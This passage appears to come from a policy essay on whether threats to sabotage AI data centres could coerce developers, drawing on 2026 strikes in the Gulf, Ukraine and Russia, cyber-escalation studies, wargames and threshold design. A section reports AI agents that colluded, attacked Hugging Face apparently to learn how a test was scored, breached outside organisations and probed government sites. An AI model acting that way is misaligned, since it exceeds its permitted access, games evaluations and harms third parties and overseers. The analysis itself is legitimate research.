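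Two days after the strikes, the Associated Press described the disruption as localised and limited (*Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*, WTOP News, 2026). But in April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. In September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). By then most customers had moved their work elsewhere.

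The United States and Israel also attacked data centres in Tehran. On 11 March a missile hit the lower floors of a data centre belonging to the technology arm of Bank Sepah, a large public bank that serves Iran's armed forces, according to Gooya News' *حمله موشکی به دیتاسنتر بانک سپه، واکنش تند قرارگاه خاتم الانبیا* (2026). Iranian state media reported that at least one bank employee died. The same day, an Iranian military spokesman said the attack was "forcing our hand" to target American- and Israeli-linked banks and economic centres across the region, according to a Reuters report in ARY News, *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026). This is the clearest case of a government widening its list of targets in response to a strike on a data centre, although the spokesman objected to an attack on a bank and did not mention its computers.

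### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

On 23 September 2026 a Russian attack on a data centre in Kyiv disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026) reports that the attack killed four people and that Russia justified its strikes by claiming Ukrainian military intelligence used the data centres.

Ukraine retaliated between 8 and 18 October with drone strikes on five data centres. Three belonged to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, and one to the social media company VK. The bank Sberbank was building the fifth. Yandex halted operations at two of its sites and lost several modules at the third. It confirmed that nobody was injured at its site in the city of Vladimir. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) reports problems with more than 80 of Yandex's cloud services, including one that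 lets other companies use its language models. Sberbank and VK said their services kept running, although VK's users reported disruption.

President Zelensky said of the first strike, "We always respond in kind." Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) quotes a pro-war Russian blogger who wrote that both countries had treated data centres as an informal red line until President Putin crossed it. If the blogger is right, this restraint lasted through more than four years of war and then broke down on both sides in about two weeks. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* reports that a senior official told Politico the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that two could play this game.

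Ukraine's retaliation does not seem to have made Russia stop. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports that on 2 December Russia's defence ministry announced a drone attack on a data centre in Dnipro. The extent of the damage is unknown, but Russia was evidently not deterred from an attack it chose to publicise. Each side accepted the other's strikes as part of the war and continued its own.

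### What these cases imply about the risk of nuclear war

Ukraine's strikes are the closest real case to the one MAIM envisages. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged AI computing sites inside Russia, a nuclear power, and Russia is not known to have threatened nuclear war in response. It discussed how to protect its data centres and continued its conventional attacks.

In the earlier example, a missile strike on a data centre had a 30% chance of starting a nuclear war. If each of Ukraine's five strikes had independently carried that risk, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been about 17%. At 5% per strike, it would have been 77%. The record therefore suggests that the risk was well below 30% in these conditions but, like the record of nuclear crises, it cannot show how far below. The five strikes are also weaker evidence than five separate cases would be, because they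 came within eleven days, in the same war, and from the same attacker.

A strike by the United States or China on the other's data centres would probably be more dangerous than Ukraine's drone strikes on Russia. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so their leaders never had to decide whether a strike on a data centre was a reason to start one. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to fear that the drones were the start of an attack on its arsenal. If the United States and China were at peace, the leaders of the country attacked would have to decide at the same time whether to go to war and whether the strike was the start of an attack on their nuclear weapons.

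Delaney thinks that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. The threat of such an attack would then be easier to believe, but it would add less pressure, because the developer would already face much of the danger that the threat was supposed to create. The remaining danger would be that the war turned nuclear.

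### What makes a strike more dangerous

A threat against a data centre in the Gulf should be easier to believe than one against a data centre in the United States. Iran damaged an American company's property, but in the UAE and Bahrain, which were themselves under attack because they host American bases. An Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware said that the more sensitive American government work runs only in data centres inside the United States. A strike in the Gulf is therefore less likely to damage something the American military cannot do without, and it leaves the American homeland untouched. However, threatening a Gulf site would do little to stop an American project unless the developer was training its models there.

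A strike on American or Chinese soil would be a direct attack on a nuclear power, and the weapon itself might cause alarm. Nobody is likely to mistake a slow, lightly armed drone for a nuclear attack, but China would need intercontinental missiles to hit the American mainland from its own territory. In a note on conventional strikes, Delaney mentions the DF-41 and DF-5B, both of which China built to carry nuclear warheads. American officers tracking one could not tell what kind of warhead it carried, and their government would have perhaps half an hour to decide what to do.

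The United States could fire shorter-range weapons at China from ships or aircraft, but Chinese leaders might not be able to rule out nuclear warheads on those either. An attacker could reduce the danger by announcing the strike in advance, if the other side believed the announcement. This is the kind of risk Schelling described, because it depends on what frightened people conclude in a short time.

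A strike on a data centre could look like part of a larger attack if other targets are hit on the same day. When Ukraine attacked Yandex's largest data centre, it also struck a research institute for missile launch complexes and a centre for eliminating intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Russia is not known to have treated this as an attempt to disarm it. China or the United States might be more alarmed by a similar combination of targets, because its rival, unlike Ukraine, has nuclear weapons and could use them to exploit the damage.

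It would also be hard to damage an AI project without damaging other things. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's military AI programmes rely on some of the same computing resources, advanced chips and civilian specialists as commercial developers. Russia's arbitration courts reportedly had to postpone or cancel hearings after the October strikes. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts attacks on the power plants that supply data centres on the same rung as attacks on the data centres themselves, but a power plant may also supply a city. In November Russia claimed to have hit a Ukrainian data centre and high-voltage substations in the same operation, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. The victim of such an attack could not easily tell whether the attacker wanted to stop an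 AI project or cripple the victim's economy.

The type of target seems to have mattered more than deaths in prompting retaliation, though there are too few cases to be confident. The strikes in Kyiv and Tehran both killed people and led to reprisals or threats of them. But Iran's spokesman complained that the enemy had attacked a bank, and Zelensky spoke of responding in kind. Building data centres far from cities, as MAIM's supporters recommend, would save lives, but a government might still retaliate for losing one.

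These cases provide no evidence about anonymous attacks, which would be a poor tool of coercion anyway. The Revolutionary Guards and Russia's defence ministry announced their strikes, and the Ukrainian company Fire Point boasted online about what its drones had hit.

A state that openly struck a developer's data centre would have to justify the strike. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that a data centre is a lawful military target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it would bring a concrete military advantage. Iran and Russia both pointed to military uses. A state that acted against a civilian project because of what it might become in two years could not easily make that claim, and the developer's government could more easily win support for retaliation.

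### Whether developers could protect their data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. The attacks of 2026 did not test this directly, but much slower drones got through. AWS's guards, fences and alarms are meant to keep out intruders and don't help against an attack from the air. In Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Russia has too little air defence to cover such a large country.

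However, Gulf states rank data centres below oil refineries and desalination plants when they allocate air defences, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. A government that considered a single AI project vital could surround it with its best defences, which might work against drones. It would need interceptors to stop missiles, and the same Fortune article reports that the war with Iran had drained American stocks of Patriot interceptors. The claim about hypersonic missiles is therefore plausible, but it rests more on the limits of present defences than on events in 2026.

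Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that burying a data centre is impractical. They estimate that it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, adding chips later might be impossible, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. The size of recent data centres supports their argument. The Yandex site in Kaluga covers about 130,000 square metres and can draw 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Its floor area is roughly fourteen times the figure that Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* gives for a conventional data centre.

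After the October strikes, a Russian regional governor suggested putting data centres in disused open-pit mines and quarries. This would be much easier than tunnelling and might give some protection from drones, though probably not from heavy missiles. Time is probably a bigger obstacle to building underground than engineering. A developer with OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher could not wait several extra years for an underground site, though one that expected a longer race could.

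Spreading a project over many sites may be a more realistic form of protection. Bendett said Russia would have to keep striking a hundred different sites to knock out Ukraine's internet. Ukraine also keeps important data on servers in allied countries. Russia requires companies to store data in the country, and a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow. Yandex had held drills for losing one of its six data centres, and AWS had designed its Gulf regions to survive the loss of one zone. Both companies had prepared for accidents, which rarely strike several places at once, but Ukraine hit three of Yandex's data centres in four days.

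AI training is harder to disperse than internet service. One site that Ukraine hit housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Delaney notes that a developer could try to train a model across several distant sites, but that AI computing is currently very centralised and changing this would take time and money.

How long a strike would delay a project is uncertain. Most experts the Associated Press consulted for the Fortune article expected repairs in Russia to take months, if not years. But Oleg Shakirov, a cybersecurity policy researcher, told Politico that nobody really knew how much damage there was. He added that Russia has to import most of the equipment, which sanctions and high global demand make difficult. American developers would face the same demand but not the sanctions, so they could probably recover faster.

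### Whether the risk is in the usable range

The concentration of AI computing affects whether the threat of a strike could coerce a developer. Suppose again that the project is worth 50 to the developer, that its success would cost the threatener 50, and that war would cost each side 100. If a strike has an 80% chance of halting the project, the developer should give way when the risk of war is above about 9%. The threatener would be willing to strike even a developer that never gave way if the risk were below about 44%. The threat could therefore be both believable and strong enough to coerce the developer across the wide range of risks between these figures.

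Now suppose the developer spreads its project over enough sites to cut the strike's chance of success to 20%. The developer would give way only if the risk was above about 29%, but the threatener would be willing to strike a defiant developer only if the risk was below about 17%. To restore its chance of success, the threatener would have to attack many more data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* places such a large-scale attack on the top rung of its ladder. If each strike carried a 5% risk of war, the combined risk from ten strikes would be about 40%.

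If a strike on a concentrated project carried only a 5% risk of war, the threat would be believable but too weak to stop the developer, which would take a 9% risk. It would probably lead to an attack instead of a concession, which is roughly what happened between Russia and Ukraine. A strike on the American or Chinese homeland probably carries more than a 5% risk, perhaps enough to make a developer stop, but that risk can't be measured from the wars of 2026.

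## Evidence from cyber operations and cyber wargames

A cyberattack on a developer's computers is easier to threaten than a missile strike, because the attacker risks less by carrying it out. But brinkmanship works only if the target sees a real danger that the conflict will get worse. Governments have broken into each other's networks for more than two decades, so the record of cyber operations is much longer than the record of strikes on data centres. But most of these operations were spying, and few aimed to stop a technology project.

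### How often cyberattacks have escalated

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness count cyber incidents between rival states and have found mostly restraint. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) quotes a survey by Valeriano and colleagues of incidents and responses between 2000 and 2014. In that survey, rivals tended to respond only to the milder incidents, and usually to check the intrusion rather than outdo it. Most responses were tit for tat, within one step of the original incident in severity.

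A paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion with data up to 2016. Few attacks sought a dramatic or decisive effect, and "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." The finding on deterrence counts against the hope of MAIM's supporters that early sabotage will warn a developer off.

Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state responded to cyber operations with physical force. The United States used drones against the Islamic State group in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas cyber operatives in 2019. Neither attack widened the conflict, but the targets were not states that could retaliate forcefully.

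Sabotaging an AI project is probably more dangerous than this record suggests. Governments often choose cyber operations because they want to avoid a fight, and they may have held back from the attacks most likely to start one. A low rate of escalation after document thefts is weak evidence of how a government would react if a rival wrecked a project it thought would decide its future.

### Why victims seldom hit back hard

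Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons why cyberattacks rarely escalate. The first is that the victim may have no suitable cyberweapon ready. An attacker needs a way into a particular network, and often has to build its tool for the exact system inside. Defenders can close the way in at any time. General Paul Nakasone said in 2019 that the capabilities of American cyber forces "rarely last 6 months".

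Their second reason is that even a successful attack usually does limited harm. As of 2019, no one was publicly known to have been killed directly by a cyber operation in more than thirty years of recorded operations. In 2015 an attack on Ukrainian power companies, which investigators attributed to Russia, cut off electricity to 225,000 customers for several hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, and no victim treated it as an act of war.

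Third, a state that uses a cyberweapon usually loses it, along with any spying that relied on the same access. Finally, governments rarely think a cyberattack has hurt them enough to justify bombing. Leaders also have time to calm down while they work out who attacked them and build or find a way to respond.

The same limits apply to the threatener. In Schelling's roulette example, the risk continues until the rival gives way, but a cyber campaign has to stop and start as the developer repairs its defences. Borghard and Lonergan wrote in 2019, when people did most of the work in cyber operations. AI agents that can find new ways into networks may shorten the pauses for both sides.

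Borghard and Lonergan also describe an exception. A government may use physical force if the stakes are high and it wants to escalate but has no suitable cyberweapon. They expect this to be rare, since a single cyber incident would seldom do enough damage to prompt it. But the stakes would be this high in a dispute over superintelligence like the one MAIM describes.

### What people say they would do

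In a study published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans react differently to cyberattacks than to conventional or nuclear attacks. Their earlier account for Good Authority, a political science website, describes a survey experiment in which almost 1,100 American citizens, recruited online, each read about an attack on American infrastructure. According to Schneider's slides for NSI (2018), the target was a power plant, and the story had nine versions, each combining a type of weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with a result (economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout).

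In scenarios where an attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack on that scale, or may find it less frightening because there are no bombs. They also note that victims can identify the source of an air strike more easily than the source of a cyberattack.

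The gap of 13 percentage points fits the idea that cyberattacks are less likely to escalate. Still, about two in five respondents wanted air strikes, so a cyberattack that killed thousands would carry a substantial risk of escalation. Sabotage that ruined a training run would probably kill nobody and provoke much less anger. The survey measured what citizens would support, which may differ from what a president would order.

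*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a survey of 800 people and a set of crisis games that found even more caution. About 52% of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred an escalatory offensive. In the games, players acting as leaders in Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other countries. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders a way out of a crisis by letting them respond without military force.

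Military trainees seem more willing to retaliate. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet read that an attack near the Somali coast had killed or injured four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose a response from options that included doing nothing, sanctions, cyberattacks and armed force.

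Cadets were more likely to escalate after attacks that were easier for the attacker to deny, but they chose milder responses than after open attacks. The higher rate of escalation is partly due to how Sukin and Hedgecock define it, as crossing a major threshold compared with the original attack. A cadet who wanted an armed response to everything would count as escalating after a cyberattack but not after an armed one. Still, the result suggests that a developer's government might answer covert sabotage with something slightly harsher and then wait. The two sides could escalate a long way in small steps, but it would take time, and either could stop.

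### Secret sabotage, open sabotage and attribution

These findings create a dilemma for a state that wants to use cyber operations for brinkmanship. If it sabotages a developer's project secretly, the developer won't know whose demand to meet. Acting openly solves that problem, but the sabotage carries little danger if cyberattacks seldom escalate.

In the earlier example, a covert cyberattack had a 10% chance of stopping the project and a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war. If war would cost the developer 100, the risk of war would have to be about 8% to make the developer give up a project worth 10, and about 31% for a project worth 50. To have this effect, attacks would have to be far more dangerous than they have been so far.

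A long campaign might do better, because the chance of halting the project and the risk of war would both grow with each attack. After thirteen such attacks, the project would have a 25% chance of surviving, and the total risk of war would be about 12%. A developer that expected the whole campaign should stop, even if the project was worth 50. But this assumes that the thirteenth attack is as likely to succeed as the first, when the developer would have learned from the first twelve.

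It also assumes the developer believes there are twelve more attacks to come. An article in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains why that is hard to prove. A missile test makes a threat more believable, but demonstrating a cyberweapon helps the rival block it. The threatener can show what it has already used, which adds little to the threat, or hint at what it still has, which the developer may not believe.

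The difficulty of working out who was responsible for an attack also weakens the signal. Investigators may take weeks or longer, and a government that has identified the attacker may be unable to say how it knows without exposing its own spies or security flaws. Other countries may then doubt the accusation. The delay makes retaliation less likely, but the developer may also learn whose demand it faces only after it is too late to comply.

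A threatener can partly escape the dilemma by denying an attack that everyone knows it carried out. Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish between an attacker's ability to deny an attack and the victim's uncertainty about who did it. Israel said nothing for over a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility, and Iran denied attacking Saudi oil facilities in 2019 despite video evidence. A state could likewise sabotage a training run, deny it in public and privately tell the developer's government what it wanted.

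Admitting an attack privately while publicly disclaiming responsibility would deliver the message but would not create the danger, because the public disclaimer is meant to let the victim's leaders avoid retaliating without looking weak at home. A private admission therefore suits a strategy of denial, which relies on the damage itself, better than brinkmanship, which requires the targeted developer to fear what its own angry public might demand.

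*Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, found that people supported retaliation less when officials were less sure who was responsible for a cyberattack, but gave rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies. An American public that already suspected China of planning to sabotage AI projects might need little evidence to blame it, and Chinese citizens might be just as quick to blame the United States.

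People also infer state sponsorship without being told of it. Sukin and Hedgecock told 245 of their cadets about an insurgent group without naming a sponsor, and 58% guessed that a state was behind it. Forty-four cadets named Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia.

### Wargames with access to nuclear command systems

Cyberattacks on the systems that carry orders to a country's nuclear forces are the ones most likely to frighten it. No public collection of such cases exists, so *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to study how people might behave. The game was played by 580 people in 115 teams, at military colleges, universities and other institutions in several countries. Most players were American, and 56% had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About 15% described themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts.

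Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Teams chose their responses from a list of sixteen actions and wrote a plan.

The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber tool that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the neighbour had the same kind of tool. This produced four groups:

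| Team could disable the neighbour's launch systems | Neighbour could disable the team's | Nuclear alert in first scenario | Nuclear use in second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of all teams did, and all of them had the cyber tool. However, each group had fewer than thirty teams, so the 21% and 11% represent only about nine teams in total.

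Among players who faced the neighbour's tool without having one of their own, 60% said in the first scenario that it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, as did 48% in the second. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Many writers had feared instead that a state that might lose control of its arsenal would fire first.

The danger came from players' confidence in the cyber tool. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had the tool but faced no such threat used it, as did 92% of the teams that had it and faced one. More than 30% of the teams without the tool still included one in their plans. Players often described it as covert and less likely to escalate than other options, and some combined it with air strikes on the neighbour's nuclear weapons. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 also planned a cyberattack on its launch systems.

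Some threatened teams responded by giving junior commanders the authority to launch, or by making the launch automatic. One team planned to let commanders retaliate for any successful attack on its command systems, and to tell the neighbour so. This plan is close to a threat that leaves something to chance, because the team would be less able to stop a war and the neighbour would know it.

The game shows how people might use such tools, but not whether threats work. Nobody played the neighbour, so no team could be coerced or surprised by a reply. The researchers made the tool more powerful than a real one would probably be, to see whether even that would lead to escalation. The threatened teams' caution is only weak support for brinkmanship, because they avoided nuclear war without giving up the disputed region. Similarly, a threatened developer might be just as careful with its missiles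 but keep training its model.

The results suggest that a state that trusted a cyber tool too much might start sabotage it would otherwise have judged too dangerous. They also suggest that a developer whose AI could disable a rival's nuclear command systems might become the bolder side. The rival might hold back instead of striking first, as the threatened teams did, though those teams did not have to imagine living under the neighbour's permanent dominance.

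### How a cyber operation could go further than intended

The historical record is less reassuring about operations that go wrong during a crisis. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber conflict is stable only in some situations, and they look for the circumstances in which cyber capabilities might instead invite war. Peacetime restraint may therefore be a poor predictor of how two governments would act in a confrontation when both already expect an attack.

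Attackers cannot be sure what their code will do. Borghard and Lonergan note that a spy who tampers with equipment before delivery cannot know how the target's system will react, or whether anyone will ever switch the equipment on. Stuxnet, the code that attacked Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers around the world, although it did damage only where its makers intended. An attack meant to slow one training run could disable a cloud service that hospitals or the armed forces also use.

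Spying can also look like preparation for an attack, since an intruder needs to get into the network for either purpose. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines this danger in a crisis between the United States and China, but notes that scholars disagree about whether cyber capabilities make such crises more likely to escalate. MAIM could make the problem worse because sabotage follows espionage on its escalation ladder, so a developer that found a spy in its systems would have reason to expect sabotage soon.

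The most dangerous mistakes involve nuclear forces. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes three ways in which a state might wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking its nuclear deterrent. For example, the state might mistake spying for an attack, or malware might spread accidentally from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. Lindsay adds in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that hacking into nuclear command systems during a crisis could confuse decision-makers and lead them to miscalculate.

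These risks depend on how countries build their networks. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that centralised command systems may tempt a state to escalate deliberately, while complex networks that mix nuclear and ordinary functions make unintended escalation more likely. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies conflict and arms control, expects conventional and nuclear forces to become more entangled. If armed forces come to use the same AI data centres for both, an attack on one of those centres could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

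So cyber sabotage might carry more risk than the incident data suggest, but much of that risk would be useless for coercion. The threatener would not know that its code had reached a nuclear system, and the developer might not know that the intrusion was an accident. Neither side could use a danger it did not see as leverage, as was also true in the Cuban missile crisis.

### When AI agents broke into outside systems

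In 2026 AI systems carried out several intrusions that no government had ordered. Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

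The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its August report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

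On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*).

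American politicians treated these events mainly as failures by companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic are American and had admitted responsibility, so the US government had little reason to suspect a foreign attack in these cases.

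A government could plausibly mistake such an event for state sabotage, though this is an inference. An attack by hundreds of coordinated agents would look like the work of a well-funded organisation. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely source. If the victim had been a Chinese AI company during a confrontation with the United States, Chinese leaders would have had to decide in that week whether the American government was behind it. They might not have believed OpenAI's explanation afterwards, because a state hiding its sabotage could give the same one.

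The opposite mistake is also possible. If a developer that had recently received threats of sabotage found its research infrastructure compromised, as OpenAI did in July, it might blame a rival until it discovered that its own agents were responsible. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives a smaller example, in which news reports described a major cyberattack on a Florida water plant, but the cause was an employee's mistake.

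Most evidence on cyber conflict suggests that the victim would wait and investigate, and the incident channel between the United States and China could help if both governments used it honestly. But under MAIM, developers are supposed to expect sabotage, so an innocent failure would look more suspicious. MAIM would also add a danger that the threatener could not switch off, because a developer that stopped its most advanced project might still be running other agents, and one of them could later break into a rival's network.

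## Unclear thresholds: models, laboratory games and state practice

A developer can comply with a threat only if it knows what to stop. A threatener could name the exact activity that would trigger sabotage, or it could warn only that it will not tolerate a bid for dominance. People on both sides of the MAIM dispute tend to argue about whether threats should be "ambiguous", but a threat can be unclear in two ways. The developer may not know where the line is, or it may know that it has crossed the line but not what will happen next.

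### Doubt about the line and doubt about the response

Schelling's argument depends on uncertainty about the response. The owner of his roulette box makes a clear demand, and the box stops when the rival complies. Only the result of each spin is uncertain. An owner who left the demand unclear would run the same risk of war without telling the rival how to end it.

A threatener that is vague about the line usually still decides whether to act. It either knows when it would act and keeps quiet, or has not made up its mind. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy organisation, sees Schelling's idea in "calculated ambiguity", the US practice of not saying exactly when the country would use nuclear weapons. But a president who "might" use them still has the choice, and Schelling thought such threats were weak. The practice fits his argument only if the president could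 lose some control over the decision in a crisis.

Doubt about where the line lies weakens the threat. In the earlier example, a developer whose project was worth 10, and who would lose 100 in a war, should stop if the risk of war was above 9%. A response with a 20% risk of war would be enough to deter it if the line were clear. But if the developer thinks there is only a 30% chance that its next step crosses the line, the risk falls to 6% and it should carry on.

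However, a vague line also puts some pressure on a developer still well short of it. Suppose a project has ten steps, each worth 3 to the developer, and crossing the line brings a 20% chance of a war with a loss of 100, which is an expected loss of 20. A developer that knows the line is at step eight will take seven steps safely and stop. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps, the first step has a 10% chance of crossing it and an expected loss of 2, so the developer takes it. Each time nothing happens, the chance that the next step crosses the line rises, to one in nine, then one in eight. The fifth step would have an expected loss of 3.3, so the developer stops after four.

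In this example, the developer takes four steps under the vague line instead of seven. But there is a 40% chance that the developer crosses the line in taking them, and therefore an 8% chance of a war that a clear line would have avoided.

### The case for leaving the line vague

A precise line also marks out what is allowed, so a developer can go right up to it. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to use precise lines, deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks to shape how a rival sees risk. They accept that a threat to act against "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed meaning) would be too vague to give a rival much idea of what to expect. They suggest that governments start with a loose line and use talks to clarify how they would respond to particular developments.

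Their main example is the American warning of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and they say no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. No cyberattack has brought down the American power grid, but this is weak evidence that the warning deters. A state at peace with the United States has little to gain from blacking out its cities and would probably hold back even without the warning. AI developers, by contrast, have strong reasons to keep advancing.

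Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws often rely on loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. But courts have spent centuries applying that word, and a person who misjudges it can argue the case before a judge. A developer that misjudged a rival's threshold might find out when the rival disabled its data centre.

### Intelligence recursion as a threshold

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. MIRI's David Abecassis sets three conditions for a useful line. The rival must be unable to get what the threatener fears without crossing it, and the threatener must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly.

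Recursion probably meets the first condition in the case of superintelligence, if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it is the most plausible route to it. It does worse for other dangers, such as highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology, which *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists as critical capabilities, because a developer might reach either while people still ran its research.

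Clarity is a bigger problem, because the threshold depends on the word "fully". OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research and coding is done by AI, but these could rise a long way while people still choose what to work on. The most relevant figure is how often people have to step in. Somebody still did so in more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. That share could fall gradually towards zero without reaching an obvious point at which to act. Abecassis expects this kind of smooth progress and compares it to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

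A threatener could still set a numerical threshold, such as AI agents completing 90% of week-long research tasks without help. But the company chooses the tasks, measures the results and decides whether to publish them. If a foreign government made the figure a trigger for sabotage, the company could stay below it by having a person sign off at each stage, or it could stop publishing. The reports are therefore useful to foreign governments mainly while nobody threatens to act on them. They also help China watch the United States more than they help the United States watch China, because both companies are American.

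Abecassis thinks recursion is about the latest point at which anyone could draw a line. A developer could move quickly from something acceptable, such as AI that writes software by itself, to a cyberweapon that disables a rival's nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect a recursion to take months or years, say that if it proves too fast, inspections could help governments commit to earlier lines.

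Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make recursion possible, causes other difficulties. A model trained to program better will probably also be better at AI research, so the line could catch ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it considerably after the main training run with further training or better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. These difficulties help explain why Abecassis prefers a threshold based on chips or data centres.

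### Detecting a rival's project

Chips and data centres are easier to count than research breakthroughs, but the counts can be misleading. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less on R1 than American companies spent on comparable models, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. A government that watched only hardware would have missed this progress.

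Arnold sees three further problems. Progress may come in bursts that end before analysts understand them. Progress is also spread across many organisations, with at least a dozen companies building advanced models in the United States alone. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, although many release their models openly. Finally, a spy sent to monitor a project looks much like one sent to steal it, so monitoring itself could cause a confrontation. A developer that feared sabotage might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced.

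These problems could lead a government to miss a dangerous project or to attack a harmless one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence, and prepares to sabotage it, but China is only building a national cloud computing service.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that the rival has begun a recursion. The threatener's intelligence services would notice a real one 80% of the time, but they would also raise the alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms would then be real. In the first example, a missile strike made sense only if the threatener's expected loss was more than three-eighths as bad as nuclear war. With a 70% chance of a false alarm, a real recursion would have to be about one and a quarter times as bad as nuclear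 war to justify the strike. Cutting the rate of false alarms from 10% to 2% would lower that threshold to a little over half as bad as nuclear war.

A cautious government with poor information would choose milder measures. Arnold worries that a government might instead act on weak evidence because it thinks failing to detect a real recursion would be fatal. Each side might also attack early because it expects the other to, like the householder and burglar in Schelling's example.

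A vague threshold makes false alarms harder to correct. Analysts cannot easily rule out a violation that has not been defined, and an innocent developer does not know what it would have to disprove.

### When the developer is the one being vague

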